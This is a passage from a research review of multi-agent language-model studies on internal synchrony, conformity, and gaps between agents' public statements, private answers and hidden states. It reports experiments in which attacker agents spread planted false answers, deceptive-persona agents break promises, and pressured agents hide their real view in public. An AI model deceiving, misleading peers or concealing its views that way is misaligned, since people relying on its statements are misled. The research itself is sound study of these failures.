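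The explanation requires a model's state to contain information about a reply it hasn't yet written. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found such information in several models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, to predict features of the whole reply. The networks could predict its length, the animal that would appear in a story, and the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, among other features. Larger models in the same family generally encoded more about their replies, which could also help explain why more capable models had higher synchrony.

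A simplified calculation shows that this mechanism can reproduce the results of both controls. Let A's message be a single number,

m = h + q + e

where h is the part that anyone could predict from the history, q is the part A settles on while preparing its reply, and e is randomness in choosing the words. Suppose the three are independent, with variances of 2, 2 and 1, and B's hidden state merely copies the message.

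- A's state contains h and q, so it explains 4/5 of the variation in B's state, and R² is 0.8.
- A passive reader knows h but prepares no reply, so R² is 0.4.
- If each round is about something new, A's state doesn't help predict B's state a turn later, and R² is 0.

Although B only copies a number, the score is high for a real partner, lower for a passive reader and zero with a lag. In the actual conversations, one message separates A's state from B's in the main condition, and three messages separate them with a lag of one turn. Every message involves some random choice of words, so prediction should be worse with the lag.

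The agents exchange only text, so A can influence its partner only through its messages. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), which studies groups of agents that repeatedly assess the same material, also suggests that coupling comes only from the current prompt.

This is still coupling, because B's state would have been different if A had written something else. But any two systems are coupled in this way if one reads what the other writes.

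### What the passive reader leaves out

The missing instructions to reply could alone explain the passive reader's lower score, because a hidden state at the last token depends heavily on what the model has to produce next. A copy of A with A's complete prompt would have the same SyncR² with B, apart from rounding, even if the software deleted all the copy's replies. So the difference in score between a participant and a passive reader must come from the prompt, not from having a real effect on a partner.

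The study also lacks a control for what B learns by reading A's message. Its passive reader has only the history available to A before A writes, while B has that history and the new message. A second reader, with no character to play, could serve as the control by processing the new message too. If its states predicted B's as well as A's states do, the result wouldn't require A to have anticipated B's reaction. If A's states predicted B's better, they would have to contain information about B that the reader couldn't get from the transcript.

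Such a reader should do well, because researchers can map one model's hidden states to another's even when the models haven't conversed. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, gave seven models the same prompts and recorded their states at the final token, the position that Zhang's team used. They trained networks to translate one model's states into another's for 42 ordered pairs of models. On unfamiliar prompts, the correct state was the closest match to the translation in about 81% to 85% of cases, depending on the models' relative size. A simpler method based on linear regression was correct in 54% to 63%.

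*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) tests affine maps more demandingly. It uses them to translate one model's late hidden states at every step, and another model's final layer then chooses the next word. Some pairs of models produced coherent text this way, while less similar pairs produced nonsense. These results show that a successful linear map between two models' states is weak evidence of a social process. They don't give a value for SyncR² without interaction, because both models received identical text and the studies used different scores.

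### Why the score doesn't show convergence

SyncR² pools all the turns, so a pair of models could reach 0.55 whether their synchrony stayed constant, rose, or fell over the conversation. The lag control doesn't distinguish these cases, because it compares different gaps between turns rather than early turns with late ones.

The existing data might allow a partial test. To compare relationships, the team fitted the maps once and then tested them on separate groups of examples. The team could instead group the examples by turn, using only conversations that reached the later turns. If the maps predicted better at later turns, that would show growing synchrony, but not convergence.

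Zhang and colleagues distinguish synchrony from similarity. They argue that CKA and related measures don't apply to their agents, because each agent has a different profile and goal and therefore receives different inputs. Those differences call for care in interpreting CKA, but the formula requires only matched rows, which their conversations provide. Measuring both synchrony and CKA at each turn would show separately whether one agent's state predicts its partner's and whether the two agents come to organise conversations in the same way.

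### Theory of mind and predictive coding

Zhang and colleagues also discuss two more ambitious explanations. One is theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel. While A represents its own character's emotions and intentions, B may form matching representations as it tries to understand A. The other is social predictive coding, an idea from neuroscience that brains reduce uncertainty by predicting other people's future states. They say both may contribute.

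An appendix provides some initial evidence. The team ran new conversations in which each agent began every turn with two labels. One named its emotion, chosen from eight options such as joy, fear and anger, and the other named the type of action it was taking, such as asserting or promising. The software removed these labels before the partner read the message. The team then tested whether an agent's hidden states could predict the probabilities that its partner's model assigned to each label. Only Mistral-7B version 0.3 and Llama-3-8B followed the format reliably enough for this test.

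The hidden states predicted the partner's previous and next emotions significantly better than the average distribution did, but predicted its next action only slightly better.

The partner never saw the labels, but it saw the messages that followed them. An agent that labels its turn "Joy" will probably write something cheerful, so the partner can detect the emotion from the words. Predicting the agent's next emotion may be no harder if the partner is already preparing its reply, because an insult tends to produce anger and a generous offer tends to produce joy.

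Anthropic's research on a larger model supports parts of both accounts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states that correspond to emotions. Across eight prompts, values along these directions just before the model's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their averages during the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. The state just before a reply therefore contains information about the emotional tone of the text the partner will read, as the message explanation requires.

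But the model also represented the other speaker's emotions, along directions nearly at right angles to those for the current speaker's. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same arrangement when they replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters. So the role-playing agents plausibly keep track of what their partners feel, at least by registering the emotion that a message conveys. This could help a map predict one agent's states from the other's. However, the Anthropic team found no convincing evidence that the model constantly represents a character's emotional state. The directions mostly reflected whatever emotion was relevant to the current or upcoming text.

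Whether this counts as theory of mind depends on the definition. Inferring sadness from a sad message is a modest version of it. A harder test would use characters who hide their feelings, such as a seller who urgently needs cash but acts relaxed. If the buyer's internal states still predicted the seller's urgency, and did so better than a model that had only read the transcript, there would be stronger evidence that the buyer models the seller's mind.

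Zhang and colleagues are more cautious on some points than their title suggests. They describe "neural synchrony" as a metaphor for correlations between representations, and warn against reading their results as evidence of consciousness or human mental states. They also acknowledge they haven't shown a causal link between synchrony and social behaviour. Showing one would require experiments that intervene on the models.

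### Synchrony between two speech models

No one appears to have published a replication of the study, but a separate team has looked for synchrony in spoken conversation. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) connected two instances of Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. One played a customer seeking a medical appointment, and the other the agent answering the call. The instances exchanged audio tokens, and the team could corrupt the channel by changing some of the tokens at random. They generated 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each.

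The team recorded the final layer's hidden state at each moment and calculated CKA between the two instances, rather than fitting a map. It then repeated the calculation with one recording shifted in time against the other. Without noise, CKA peaked at about 0.5 on average when the shift was close to zero, and reached 0.8 in some conversations. At long shifts, it was still about 0.25 without noise, but stayed below 0.1 when heavy noise made the speech unintelligible.

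Adding noise is a stronger test than using a passive reader, because Riera and colleagues changed the communication and kept the models' roles the same. The result shows that a working channel matters. But noise also removes the speech that both instances would otherwise have processed, so the experiment can't separate mutual influence from the effect of shared input.

Turn-taking could also explain part of the peak. While one instance speaks, the other usually listens, and they swap roles at roughly the same moments. Each instance's hidden states probably differ between speaking and listening, so switching together would raise their CKA similarity even though they are doing opposite things. Riera and colleagues suggest that shared pacing accounts for the similarity that remains at long shifts.

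They also trained small networks to predict, from a listener's earlier states, when the speaker would pause and whether it would then continue. The predictions were better than chance even when the latest available state was almost two seconds old. The simulated calls all began from the same prompt and had a similar rhythm, which may explain some of this success, so the team calls its estimates optimistic.

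## When agents say they agree, do their internal states agree?

When two agents end a conversation with the same answer, their hidden states may have become more similar, or only their words may match. Some researchers have compared stated agreement with measurements of the agents' hidden states. Others have compared it with private answers, which each agent gives without its partners seeing them. A private answer is still behaviour, because the model writes it in reply to a particular question and might reply differently to another.

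### A direction for agreement

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi and colleagues tracked stated and internal agreement through the same conversations. They gave two instances of a model opposed personas and a choice between two options, such as solving world hunger for free or for at least $200 an hour. The instances debated for ten rounds, both writing at the same time. Each message ended with a choice of A or B, which the software removed, so the partner saw only the arguments.

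The scenarios came from five datasets covering management dilemmas, seeking wealth, cooperating with copies of oneself, personality traits and international opinion surveys. The models were Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The personas didn't always produce a disagreement, and the main analysis covers only conversations that began with one.

To measure internal agreement, the team recorded each agent's hidden state 85% of the way through the layers, at the token where the model chooses A or B. They labelled the state +1 if the choice matched the partner's previous choice and −1 if it didn't, and fitted a linear probe to these labels. To compute an agent's score at turn *t*, z(t), they subtracted the average state in the training data from the agent's hidden state and projected the result onto the probe's direction. They used a single direction for the whole conversation because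 directions trained separately for each turn shift.

In individual conversations, the score was very noisy. It reversed direction at 54% to 71% of turns, depending on the model and dataset. A series of independent random numbers would reverse at about 67% of its interior points, and a random walk at 50%. The agents' stated choices were steadier. Over the ten rounds, a Ministral agent changed its choice 2.5 times on average, a Qwen agent 1.3 times and a Gemma agent 0.3 times.

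Some of the noise may come from the labels. In the published conversation about world hunger, a Ministral agent argued that charging $200 an hour was far more likely to end hunger, then chose to charge nothing. Its partner did the same in the next round. A probe trained on choices like these learns from labels that contradict the text.

The training data also limits how the direction can be interpreted. To avoid traces of abandoned opinions, the team trained the probe only on turns before either agent had changed its choice, so all the examples of agreement must come from pairs that agreed from the start. The probe may therefore partly separate scenarios with an obvious answer, where the personas had little effect, from more contentious ones.

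### Pooled agreement as a Markov process

Stated agreement becomes much more regular when many conversations are pooled. Simhi and colleagues modelled it as a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of agreeing at the next turn depends only on whether the agents agree now. The model has two parameters:

- a is the probability that an agreeing pair disagrees at the next turn.
- b is the probability that a disagreeing pair agrees at the next turn.

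If every conversation starts in disagreement, the share of pairs that agree at turn *t* is

p(t) = b / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

Suppose a is 0.05 and b is 0.15. The long-run agreement rate is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, and the gap between the current rate and the long-run rate shrinks by a fifth at every turn. The share of pairs that agree is 0.15 after one turn, 0.27 after two, about 0.50 after five and 0.67 after ten. It levels off at 0.75 because, at that rate, as many pairs stop agreeing each turn as start.

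The fitted curves missed the real agreement rates by 7.06 percentage points on average, compared with 12.22 for a constant rate. A second-order model, which also uses the turn before, reduced the error only to 6.26. The agents had the whole conversation in their contexts, but the latest turn was nearly enough to predict the pooled agreement rate.

Agents that ignored each other could produce the same curve. Suppose one agent never changes its persona, while its partner abandons an unnatural persona with probability 0.15 at each turn and returns to it with probability 0.05. Agreement would follow exactly the curve above, whatever the messages contained. Simhi and colleagues don't report a control in which each agent reconsidered alone.

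Such a control can make a large difference. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on exam questions and found 2,436 cases in which the model changed its answer after it was shown its peers' answers. In 55.1% of them, it also changed its answer when it reconsidered without any information from peers, though not always to the same one. Only 39.4% met a strict definition of conformity, in which the model kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer when shown it.

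### Internal agreement after pooling

Simhi and colleagues next averaged the internal scores over all conversations at each turn and tested whether the average followed stated agreement. They fitted a power law,

average z(t) ≈ α × p(t)^γ + β

separately for each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and tested it on conversations they had not used for fitting. They rescaled the usual R² so that 0.5 means the curve does no better than a constant. Eleven of the 15 combinations scored above 0.5. But a rescaled score of 0.55 corresponds to an ordinary R² of only 0.18, and R² reached about 0.5 in only seven combinations. In the four that scored below 0.5, the average internal score hardly changed over the conversation.

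As a control, the team shuffled the agreement labels and fitted a new direction. This lowered Ministral's average score from 0.67 to 0.42, so the result depends on having a direction related to agreement. But the control doesn't show that agreement itself changed. Each curve has three adjustable parameters and nine points to fit, and both quantities mostly rise with time, so a direction that reflected only the length of the conversation might fit as well. Testing such a direction would be a stricter control.

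The exponent γ was above 1 in every case, ranging from 1.3 to 10, the highest value the team allowed. With an exponent of 2, the internal score has completed only a quarter of its rise when stated agreement reaches half its final level. So on average, the internal score moved most when stated agreement was already common.

This is consistent with another finding from the study, that stated agreement comes before the internal shift. The team compared the scores of agents that had agreed from the start with those of agents that had just switched to their partner's choice. If the internal state had changed along with the choice, the two groups should have been indistinguishable. They were still distinguishable three turns later, although the difference shrank over time. Qwen and Gemma also used more hedging phrases after switching.

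The lag may come from an agent's own earlier messages, and need not mean that agents say they agree before they "really" do. The weights are fixed, so only text can carry an old view forward. An agent that has changed sides still has its arguments for the other side in its context, while one that agreed from the start does not. Those arguments make up a smaller share of the context with every round, which could be enough to make the internal difference fade. Researchers could test this by deleting an agent's earlier messages once it changes its choice and checking whether the lag disappears.

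### A premise that nobody states

The agreement score doesn't show what an agent would have answered otherwise. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used factual questions to test whether an agent that gives in to a majority still represents the fact behind its original answer.

They first tried to read an agent's answer to multiple-choice questions from its internal states, but the method failed a basic check. When a coordinator told the agent which letter to report regardless of its own view, the letter it would have chosen should still have been detectable somewhere in those states. At the layer they had chosen in advance, that letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. Since the method missed a disagreement they knew was there, finding no disagreement in other agents would not have been evidence that those agents agreed.

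They switched to two-hop questions, which require a fact that doesn't appear in the text. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the "bridge". The agent first answers alone, and the experiment continues only if that answer is right. Then three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again. The bridge to Rome would be Italy, but nobody mentions either country. If a trace of Spain turns up in the hidden state as the agent begins to write "Rome", the agent can't have copied it from the conversation.

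### The Jacobian lens

Ni and Zou read the bridge with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as a refinement of an older method, the logit lens. To predict the next token, a language model multiplies the final layer's hidden state by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works poorly when the earlier layer stores information in a different format from the final layer.

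The Jacobian lens first converts the state into the final layer's format:

scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)  where  J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The derivative is a table showing how much each entry of the final hidden state changes when an entry of h_ℓ changes slightly. The Anthropic team averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand texts, including effects on later tokens as well as the current one. The top-scoring tokens are therefore those that a state like h_ℓ generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The lens can list only single tokens, and its creators describe it as approximate and incomplete.

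Ni and Zou measured how often the original bridge was among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, out of vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000. They averaged this over a set of layers and subtracted the same average for an unrelated bridge. A score of 1 would mean that the original bridge always made the top 100 and the unrelated one never did. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data.

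### Silent dissent

The table shows results for agents facing three peers. The bridge scores cover only agents that gave in. For the last two columns, Ni and Zou replaced the agent's first answer with the words "answer submitted".

| Model | Gave in | Bridge, Jacobian lens | Bridge, logit lens | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
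| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented their original premise. Ni and Zou call this silent dissent. Llama's score of 0.03 was statistically above zero but negligible.

When agents gave in, their internal states also differed. On the same questions, the bridge score was lower when agents gave in than when their peers had agreed with them. It was 89% as high in the smaller Qwen model, 52% in the larger one, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama. Agents that gave in also represented the peers' bridge more than agents whose conversations only mentioned the wrong answer, so on average their internal states contained traces of both premises.

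The bridge is detectable but rarely ranks near the top, so the size of the effect depends on the cut-off. If only the top ten tokens count, the smaller Qwen model scores 0.12 and the others score zero. Without a cut-off, the logit lens also ranks the original bridge above the unrelated one, and in Gemma it does so slightly better than the Jacobian lens.

An agent's hidden state might contain the premise, Spain, only because the agent can see that it first answered "Madrid". Hiding that answer tests this possibility. With the answer hidden, the premise was still detectable in all four models, including Llama. It was also detectable in agents that had never answered before. A model can thus compute the premise again from the question while it states the majority's answer.

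Hiding a model's own earlier answer from it also changed how often it gave in. The smaller Qwen model gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, so its apparent independence came largely from seeing that answer. Llama gave in less often, on 71% of questions instead of 90%. Whether an agent gives in can therefore depend on whether the software includes its earlier answer in its context.

Another control suggests that having the question in context isn't enough to make a model compute the bridge. When a coordinator instructed agents to give a wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the bridge score fell to 0.25 in the smaller Qwen model and to 0.04 or less in the others. A high score is therefore informative. But an agent that already has an answer to give may not work out its own, so a low score doesn't show that it has accepted the majority's view.

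### Does the premise affect the answer?

A hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Ni and Zou added the original bridge's direction to the hidden states of agents that had given in. The original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they added an unrelated bridge. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama, even though adding the direction of the original answer itself worked in every model.

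Strengthening the representation of Spain could lead the Qwen models back to Madrid. In Gemma, the bridge was about as readable as in the larger Qwen model, but strengthening it had no effect. Ni and Zou note that their method may have missed the way Gemma uses the bridge. They also call these tests exploratory because they chose the most effective strength after running them. In the larger Qwen model, the uncertainty ranges for the original and unrelated bridges meet.

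Another limitation is that the peers were scripted, whereas real debaters argue and change their minds. When three copies of each model debated freely, Llama was the only model in which enough agents gave up a correct answer to allow analysis. Those 29 agents had a bridge score of 0.20. Ni and Zou also tried counting each agent's vote as the answer that ranked best in its hidden states instead of the one it stated. In the first round, these hidden votes were no more accurate than the stated votes for any model.

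### Evidence that the internal answer changes too

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found that peer pressure changes a model's internal states as well as its output. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly on its own, along with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Llama gave the wrong answer 75.75% of the time. A probe trained on its hidden states from runs without pressure identified the correct answer in only 18.8% of cases under pressure. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the hidden states pointed to the wrong answer rather than just becoming less clear.

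That figure comes from the final layer, where the hidden state already determines the output, so the probe's result was almost bound to match what the model wrote. In a more informative test, Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state from the run without pressure, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. This placed the change between layers 14 and 18 of 32, so pressure altered the computation well before the model produced a word. From layer 18 on, the replacement restored 96% of the lost probability.

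The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Llama's representation of the answer can switch to the majority's answer while a trace of the premise for its own answer remains, or becomes detectable again when the context changes. Llama also gave in most often of Ni and Zou's four models and kept the least of its original premise. An agent can agree with its peers at one stage of the computation but not at another, so "internal agreement" isn't a single quantity.

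In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), an agent with a deceptive persona broke its word in 83% of the rounds in which it promised to cooperate, compared with 1% for a neutral persona. Its hidden states reflected whether it intended to keep the promise, which its private reasoning text did not reveal. But the researchers recorded those states as the agent declared its move, so they may reflect only the move and don't show that the agent already planned to break the promise when making it.

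### A planted false answer

Private answers are easier to collect than hidden states because researchers can get them from any model they can query. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten instances of one model in a chatroom to discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. They instructed one or three of the instances to argue for the same false answer and did not warn the rest. After each round, they asked each ordinary agent the question separately and hid its reply from the other agents. A judge model labelled these private answers and the agents' public messages.

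The study covered six models and 143 questions. Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three attackers, the ordinary agents gave the false answer privately on 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly on only 19.7%.

One question was where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer is Amsterdam, but three attackers named Orchies. An agent called Grace privately answered Orchies both before and after the second round, but in the chat between those two answers she only remarked on the discrepancy and asked what might explain it. In 58% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent's public message likewise hedged or ignored the claim.

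Part of this gap could come from the format, since the private question requires an answer and a chat does not. But agents with the true answer took a side more often, rejecting the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, while agents with the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3% of theirs. Changes of mind after speaking don't explain the gap either, since the pattern was almost the same when no message came between an agent's turn and its private answer.

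A more serious concern is that the private question may have led agents to summarize the chat, because its wording included an instruction to use their knowledge "and what was discussed". Huang and colleagues therefore asked a sample of agents again, with the same saved contexts, for the answer each agent believed to be correct. Of the false answers, 86.4% stayed false and 9.1% became true. The share of agents in this sample with the false answer at the end fell from 58.8% to 53.1%. Most of the effect therefore remains after the change of wording, at least in what these agents answer.

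### How the false answer spreads

Ordinary agents were more likely to switch to the false answer when more of the other ordinary agents had already adopted it. The chance of switching in a given round rose from 9% when none had to 66% when at least five had. Huang and colleagues conclude that attackers start the spread and ordinary agents continue it.

The agents' shared context makes this hard to establish. All the ordinary agents in a group run the same model, and each private answer draws on the same last five rounds of chat. Their inputs are almost identical apart from a name, a short character description and the labels on their own messages. If the attackers' messages change one agent's answer, they will probably change the others' too. Questions on which the model is easily misled would then produce both more converted peers and a higher rate of switching. The shared-input confound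 therefore applies to answers as well as hidden states.

What an agent writes may also affect its own later answers. Among agents that had the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim had the false answer after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. Conceding a point may lead a model to adopt it, because the concession becomes part of its context. But agents that were already close to switching may also be more likely to concede.

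Extra peers gave little protection on average. In a smaller comparison with a single attacker, 39.3% of ordinary agents in groups of ten ended with the false answer, against 45.6% of agents that were alone with the attacker. The difference was not significant, and the average combined opposite effects, as peers protected OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B but made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more vulnerable. Knowing a fact beforehand didn't guarantee resistance either. On one dataset, GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's Hy3 both knew 85% of the facts at the start. With three attackers, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer on 80% of the facts it had known, and Hy3 on 25%.

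### Off the record

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) found the opposite gap, with more agreement in public than in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, two agents debated whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to favour opposite sides. At every turn, each agent wrote a public message and an off-the-record reply, which the prompt described as confidential. Only the public message entered the conversation. The message and the reply each began with one of the two possible decisions.

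In some conditions, the researchers pressured one agent not to disagree openly. Its prompt might mention, for example, a past favour or a future grant that depended on the other agent. The pressured agent's public and private decisions differed in 39.9% of turns, compared with 2.8% without the pressure. The figure for its partner, which was not pressured, was 0.6%. In one promotion debate, the pressured agent said off the record that it had publicly sided with the committee to honour its sponsor's influence, but that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

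When the prompt included a past obligation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions diverged in 92.0% of turns, GPT-5.4's in 60.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's in 9.3%. Context that reinforced the agents' roles instead of pressuring them produced almost no divergence, so added background alone doesn't explain the effect.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports a gap in the same direction. In each group of 20 agents, 16 received a private belief that opposed a policy and an instruction to fit in. Between 64% and 94% of them, depending on the model, didn't oppose the policy in public. This is weaker evidence about hidden disagreement, because the prompt supplied both the disagreement and a reason to hide it. When YS removed the instruction to fit in and the claim that others supported the policy, the rate was still 52% to 92%, but the agents were again acting on an assigned belief.

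### Why the gaps run in opposite directions

The planted-answer and off-the-record studies differ in nearly every feature that could matter.

| | Planted false answer | Off the record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A fact with one correct answer | A judgement between two reasonable options |
| Source of the agent's first view | The model's knowledge | The agent's assigned role |
| Source of pressure | Repeated, confident claims | A personal or professional cost of disagreeing |
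| Public message | Free chat, with no answer required | Must begin with a decision |
| Private question | Asks for the answer, using knowledge and the discussion | Asks for a confidential view of the same decision |

In the chatroom, the attackers' claims act as evidence. They stay in the context when the software asks the private question, so they can change the private answer. An agent can also avoid taking a side in the chat. In the role-play, the pressure comes from who will read the reply. A confidential channel removes that pressure but not the reasons for the agent's original view. The agent must also state a decision in public, so it can't stay neutral there.

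The confidential label could itself prompt a model to write reservations, because models learn from human writing, in which people often reveal reservations when they speak off the record. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat these replies as a second output for a different audience, and don't claim that they reveal what the model believes.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how well agents' stated agreement matches their private answers. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent states the majority's answer when its last private answer differed from the majority it sees. Despite its name, c includes agents that the majority has persuaded. The internalisation rate, a, is how often the agent's private answer also changes when it states the majority's answer. The higher a is, the more reliably stated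 agreement indicates private agreement.

Their mathematical model shows why the difference matters. A group can recover from an almost unanimous wrong answer only if c stays below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

where γ is the net correction rate, meaning how much more readily agents that face dissent move to the right answer than away from it. With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the group can recover only if c is below 0.55. If a falls to 0.1, the limit rises to 0.86. Agents that merely say they agree leave the group able to correct itself, because some will voice their real answer later. In tests on four sets of problems, groups generally gained less from discussion the further c rose above c*, though the relation was unclear on one set.

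Models that reason before answering withheld less but internalised more. Switching off their reasoning lowered a and made discussion more useful. These rates exclude agents like Grace because they count a private change only when the agent also states the majority's answer. In Mansuri and colleagues' discussions, every agent had to state an answer in each round. Hidden conversion on the scale that Huang and colleagues found may require a setting where agents can avoid giving a definite answer.

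### From shared answers to shared states

None of these studies measured whether two agents' hidden states became more similar. Ni and Zou's main experiment couldn't have, because its scripted peers had no hidden states. Simhi and colleagues had a score for each agent at every turn, but averaged the two agents' scores together. Tracking the gap between those scores in the same recordings would be a partial test of convergence, with a passive reader needed as a control.

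A mismatch between an agent's words and its hidden state is not evidence that agents differ from each other internally. Suppose three copies of a model all say "Rome" while still representing Spain. Each copy's answer conflicts with its hidden premise, but the three hidden states could be nearly identical. Conversely, two agents can give the same private answer for unrelated reasons.

Agreement in words is still some evidence of an internal change. Over many conversations, internal scores tended to rise with stated agreement, and Llama's computation of an answer changed well before its output did. But the number of agents who agree in a transcript can be higher or lower than the number who would give the same answer in private. It was higher in the off-the-record debates and lower in the chatroom.

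The most useful precaution for someone running a group of agents is to collect each agent's answer before the discussion, then ask again privately afterwards, wording the question in more than one way. This would show whether the discussion changed the agents' answers or only their public statements. It wouldn't show whether their hidden states had converged, but the answers could be used to check whether the agents' errors had become more correlated.

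## Experiments that switch communication on and off, and the growth of shared errors

Researchers can test how communication affects a group of agents by giving the same agents the same questions with and without it. The models, the questions and the extra time to think are the same in both conditions, so only the difference in results can come from the messages. Most of these studies compare the agents' answers rather than their hidden states. They can show whether agents that communicate share more mistakes, which is the reason internal convergence is worrying.

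### Debate against reflection

For *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. Three copies of a model first answer each question alone. In every later round, each copy receives the question, its own previous response and those of the other two copies, and answers again. The control condition, called reflection, is the same except that no copy receives the others' responses. The main runs last three rounds, and runs on a subset of 600 questions last twelve.

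The team wanted to know when an agent that changes its answer settles on the new one. They stopped agents after they had read the round's message but before they had written any reasoning, and forced them to choose an option. The table gives the share of forced choices that already matched the new answer, counting only responses in which the agent went on to change its answer.

| Model | Debate | Reflection |
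|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In debate, roughly half to two thirds of the changes were detectable before the agent started writing its argument. In those cases, the reasoning in the transcript probably justifies a choice the agent had already made.

Part of the gap may simply reflect what is in the agent's context. In debate, the context often includes a peer's recent argument for the new answer. In reflection, it mainly supports the agent's old answer, which an agent that must reply at once will tend to repeat. One control is consistent with this explanation. When the team inserted Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced choice, the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43 points to 4.6. The debate figure fell only to 52.6%, while the reflection figure more than doubled, to 48.0%,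 so the unrelated text seems to have weakened the old answer's influence more than the peers' influence. Neutral filler of the same length left the gap intact.

Batra and colleagues also measured which part of a message has the effect. They used the margin

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

where X is the agent's previous answer and Y is the answer of a peer that disagrees. In Qwen, the peers' bare answers raised the margin by 0.59 and their reasoning without the answers raised it by 1.31. These shifts multiply the odds of Y over X by about 1.8 and 3.7. *When Debate Helps* (2026) isolates the messages more tightly, by fixing the agent's first response and varying only the peer evidence. A correct peer's full response had about the same effect as two short messages endorsing the right answer on one science exam, and more than three on a test of general knowledge.

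The label on a message matters too. When the team relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own, without changing its wording, the odds shifted towards that response by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

### Blocking the path from message to answer

Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the hidden state of a later one. Researchers can block chosen links between tokens and see what changes, a method known as attention knockout. Batra and colleagues stopped every token after the peers' messages from attending to the messages that disagreed with the agent. They compared the effect with that of replacing those messages with filler:

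share removed = (m with messages − m with attention blocked) / (m with messages − m with filler)

The block removed 132% of the peers' influence in Llama and 117% in Gemma. Values above 100% mean that blocking attention lowered the margin more than replacing the messages did, and the team treats them as complete removal. In Qwen, the block removed only 80%. Eight of Qwen's 32 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 24 carry information forward in a running summary of the text. The block can't reach that summary, so the remaining fifth of the influence probably travels through it.

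A second test supports this interpretation. Information about who had written a message stayed at the message's tokens until a later layer in Qwen than in the other two models. However, the comparison includes only three models, which also differ in ways other than architecture. If this difference holds more widely, anyone who traces influence through attention alone will underestimate that influence in hybrid models such as Qwen.

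Blocking only the last token, from which the model picks its answer, removed just 20% to 30% of the influence. Most of the influence first reaches the tokens between the messages and the answer, so an agent's hidden states after it reads its peers' messages already contain much of what will change its answer.

### More unanimous mistakes

Debate barely improved the groups' accuracy. In Qwen and Gemma, the majority answer after three rounds was correct 1.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote on the first answers. In Llama, the gain was 0.5 points, which is statistically compatible with zero.

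But all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. In Qwen, this happened on 9.8% of questions after debate and 6.6% after reflection. In Llama, the rates were 19.2% and 11.8%, and in Gemma, debate added 3.6 points. These comparisons include only questions on which the software could read every agent's answer, because unreadable first answers would otherwise make debate look better than it is.

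Most of the increase comes from minorities joining majorities. When the first answers split two to one and debate made them unanimous, the group settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the group ended up right or wrong. When the original majority was wrong, all three agents ended up giving its answer after debate 76% of the time in both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

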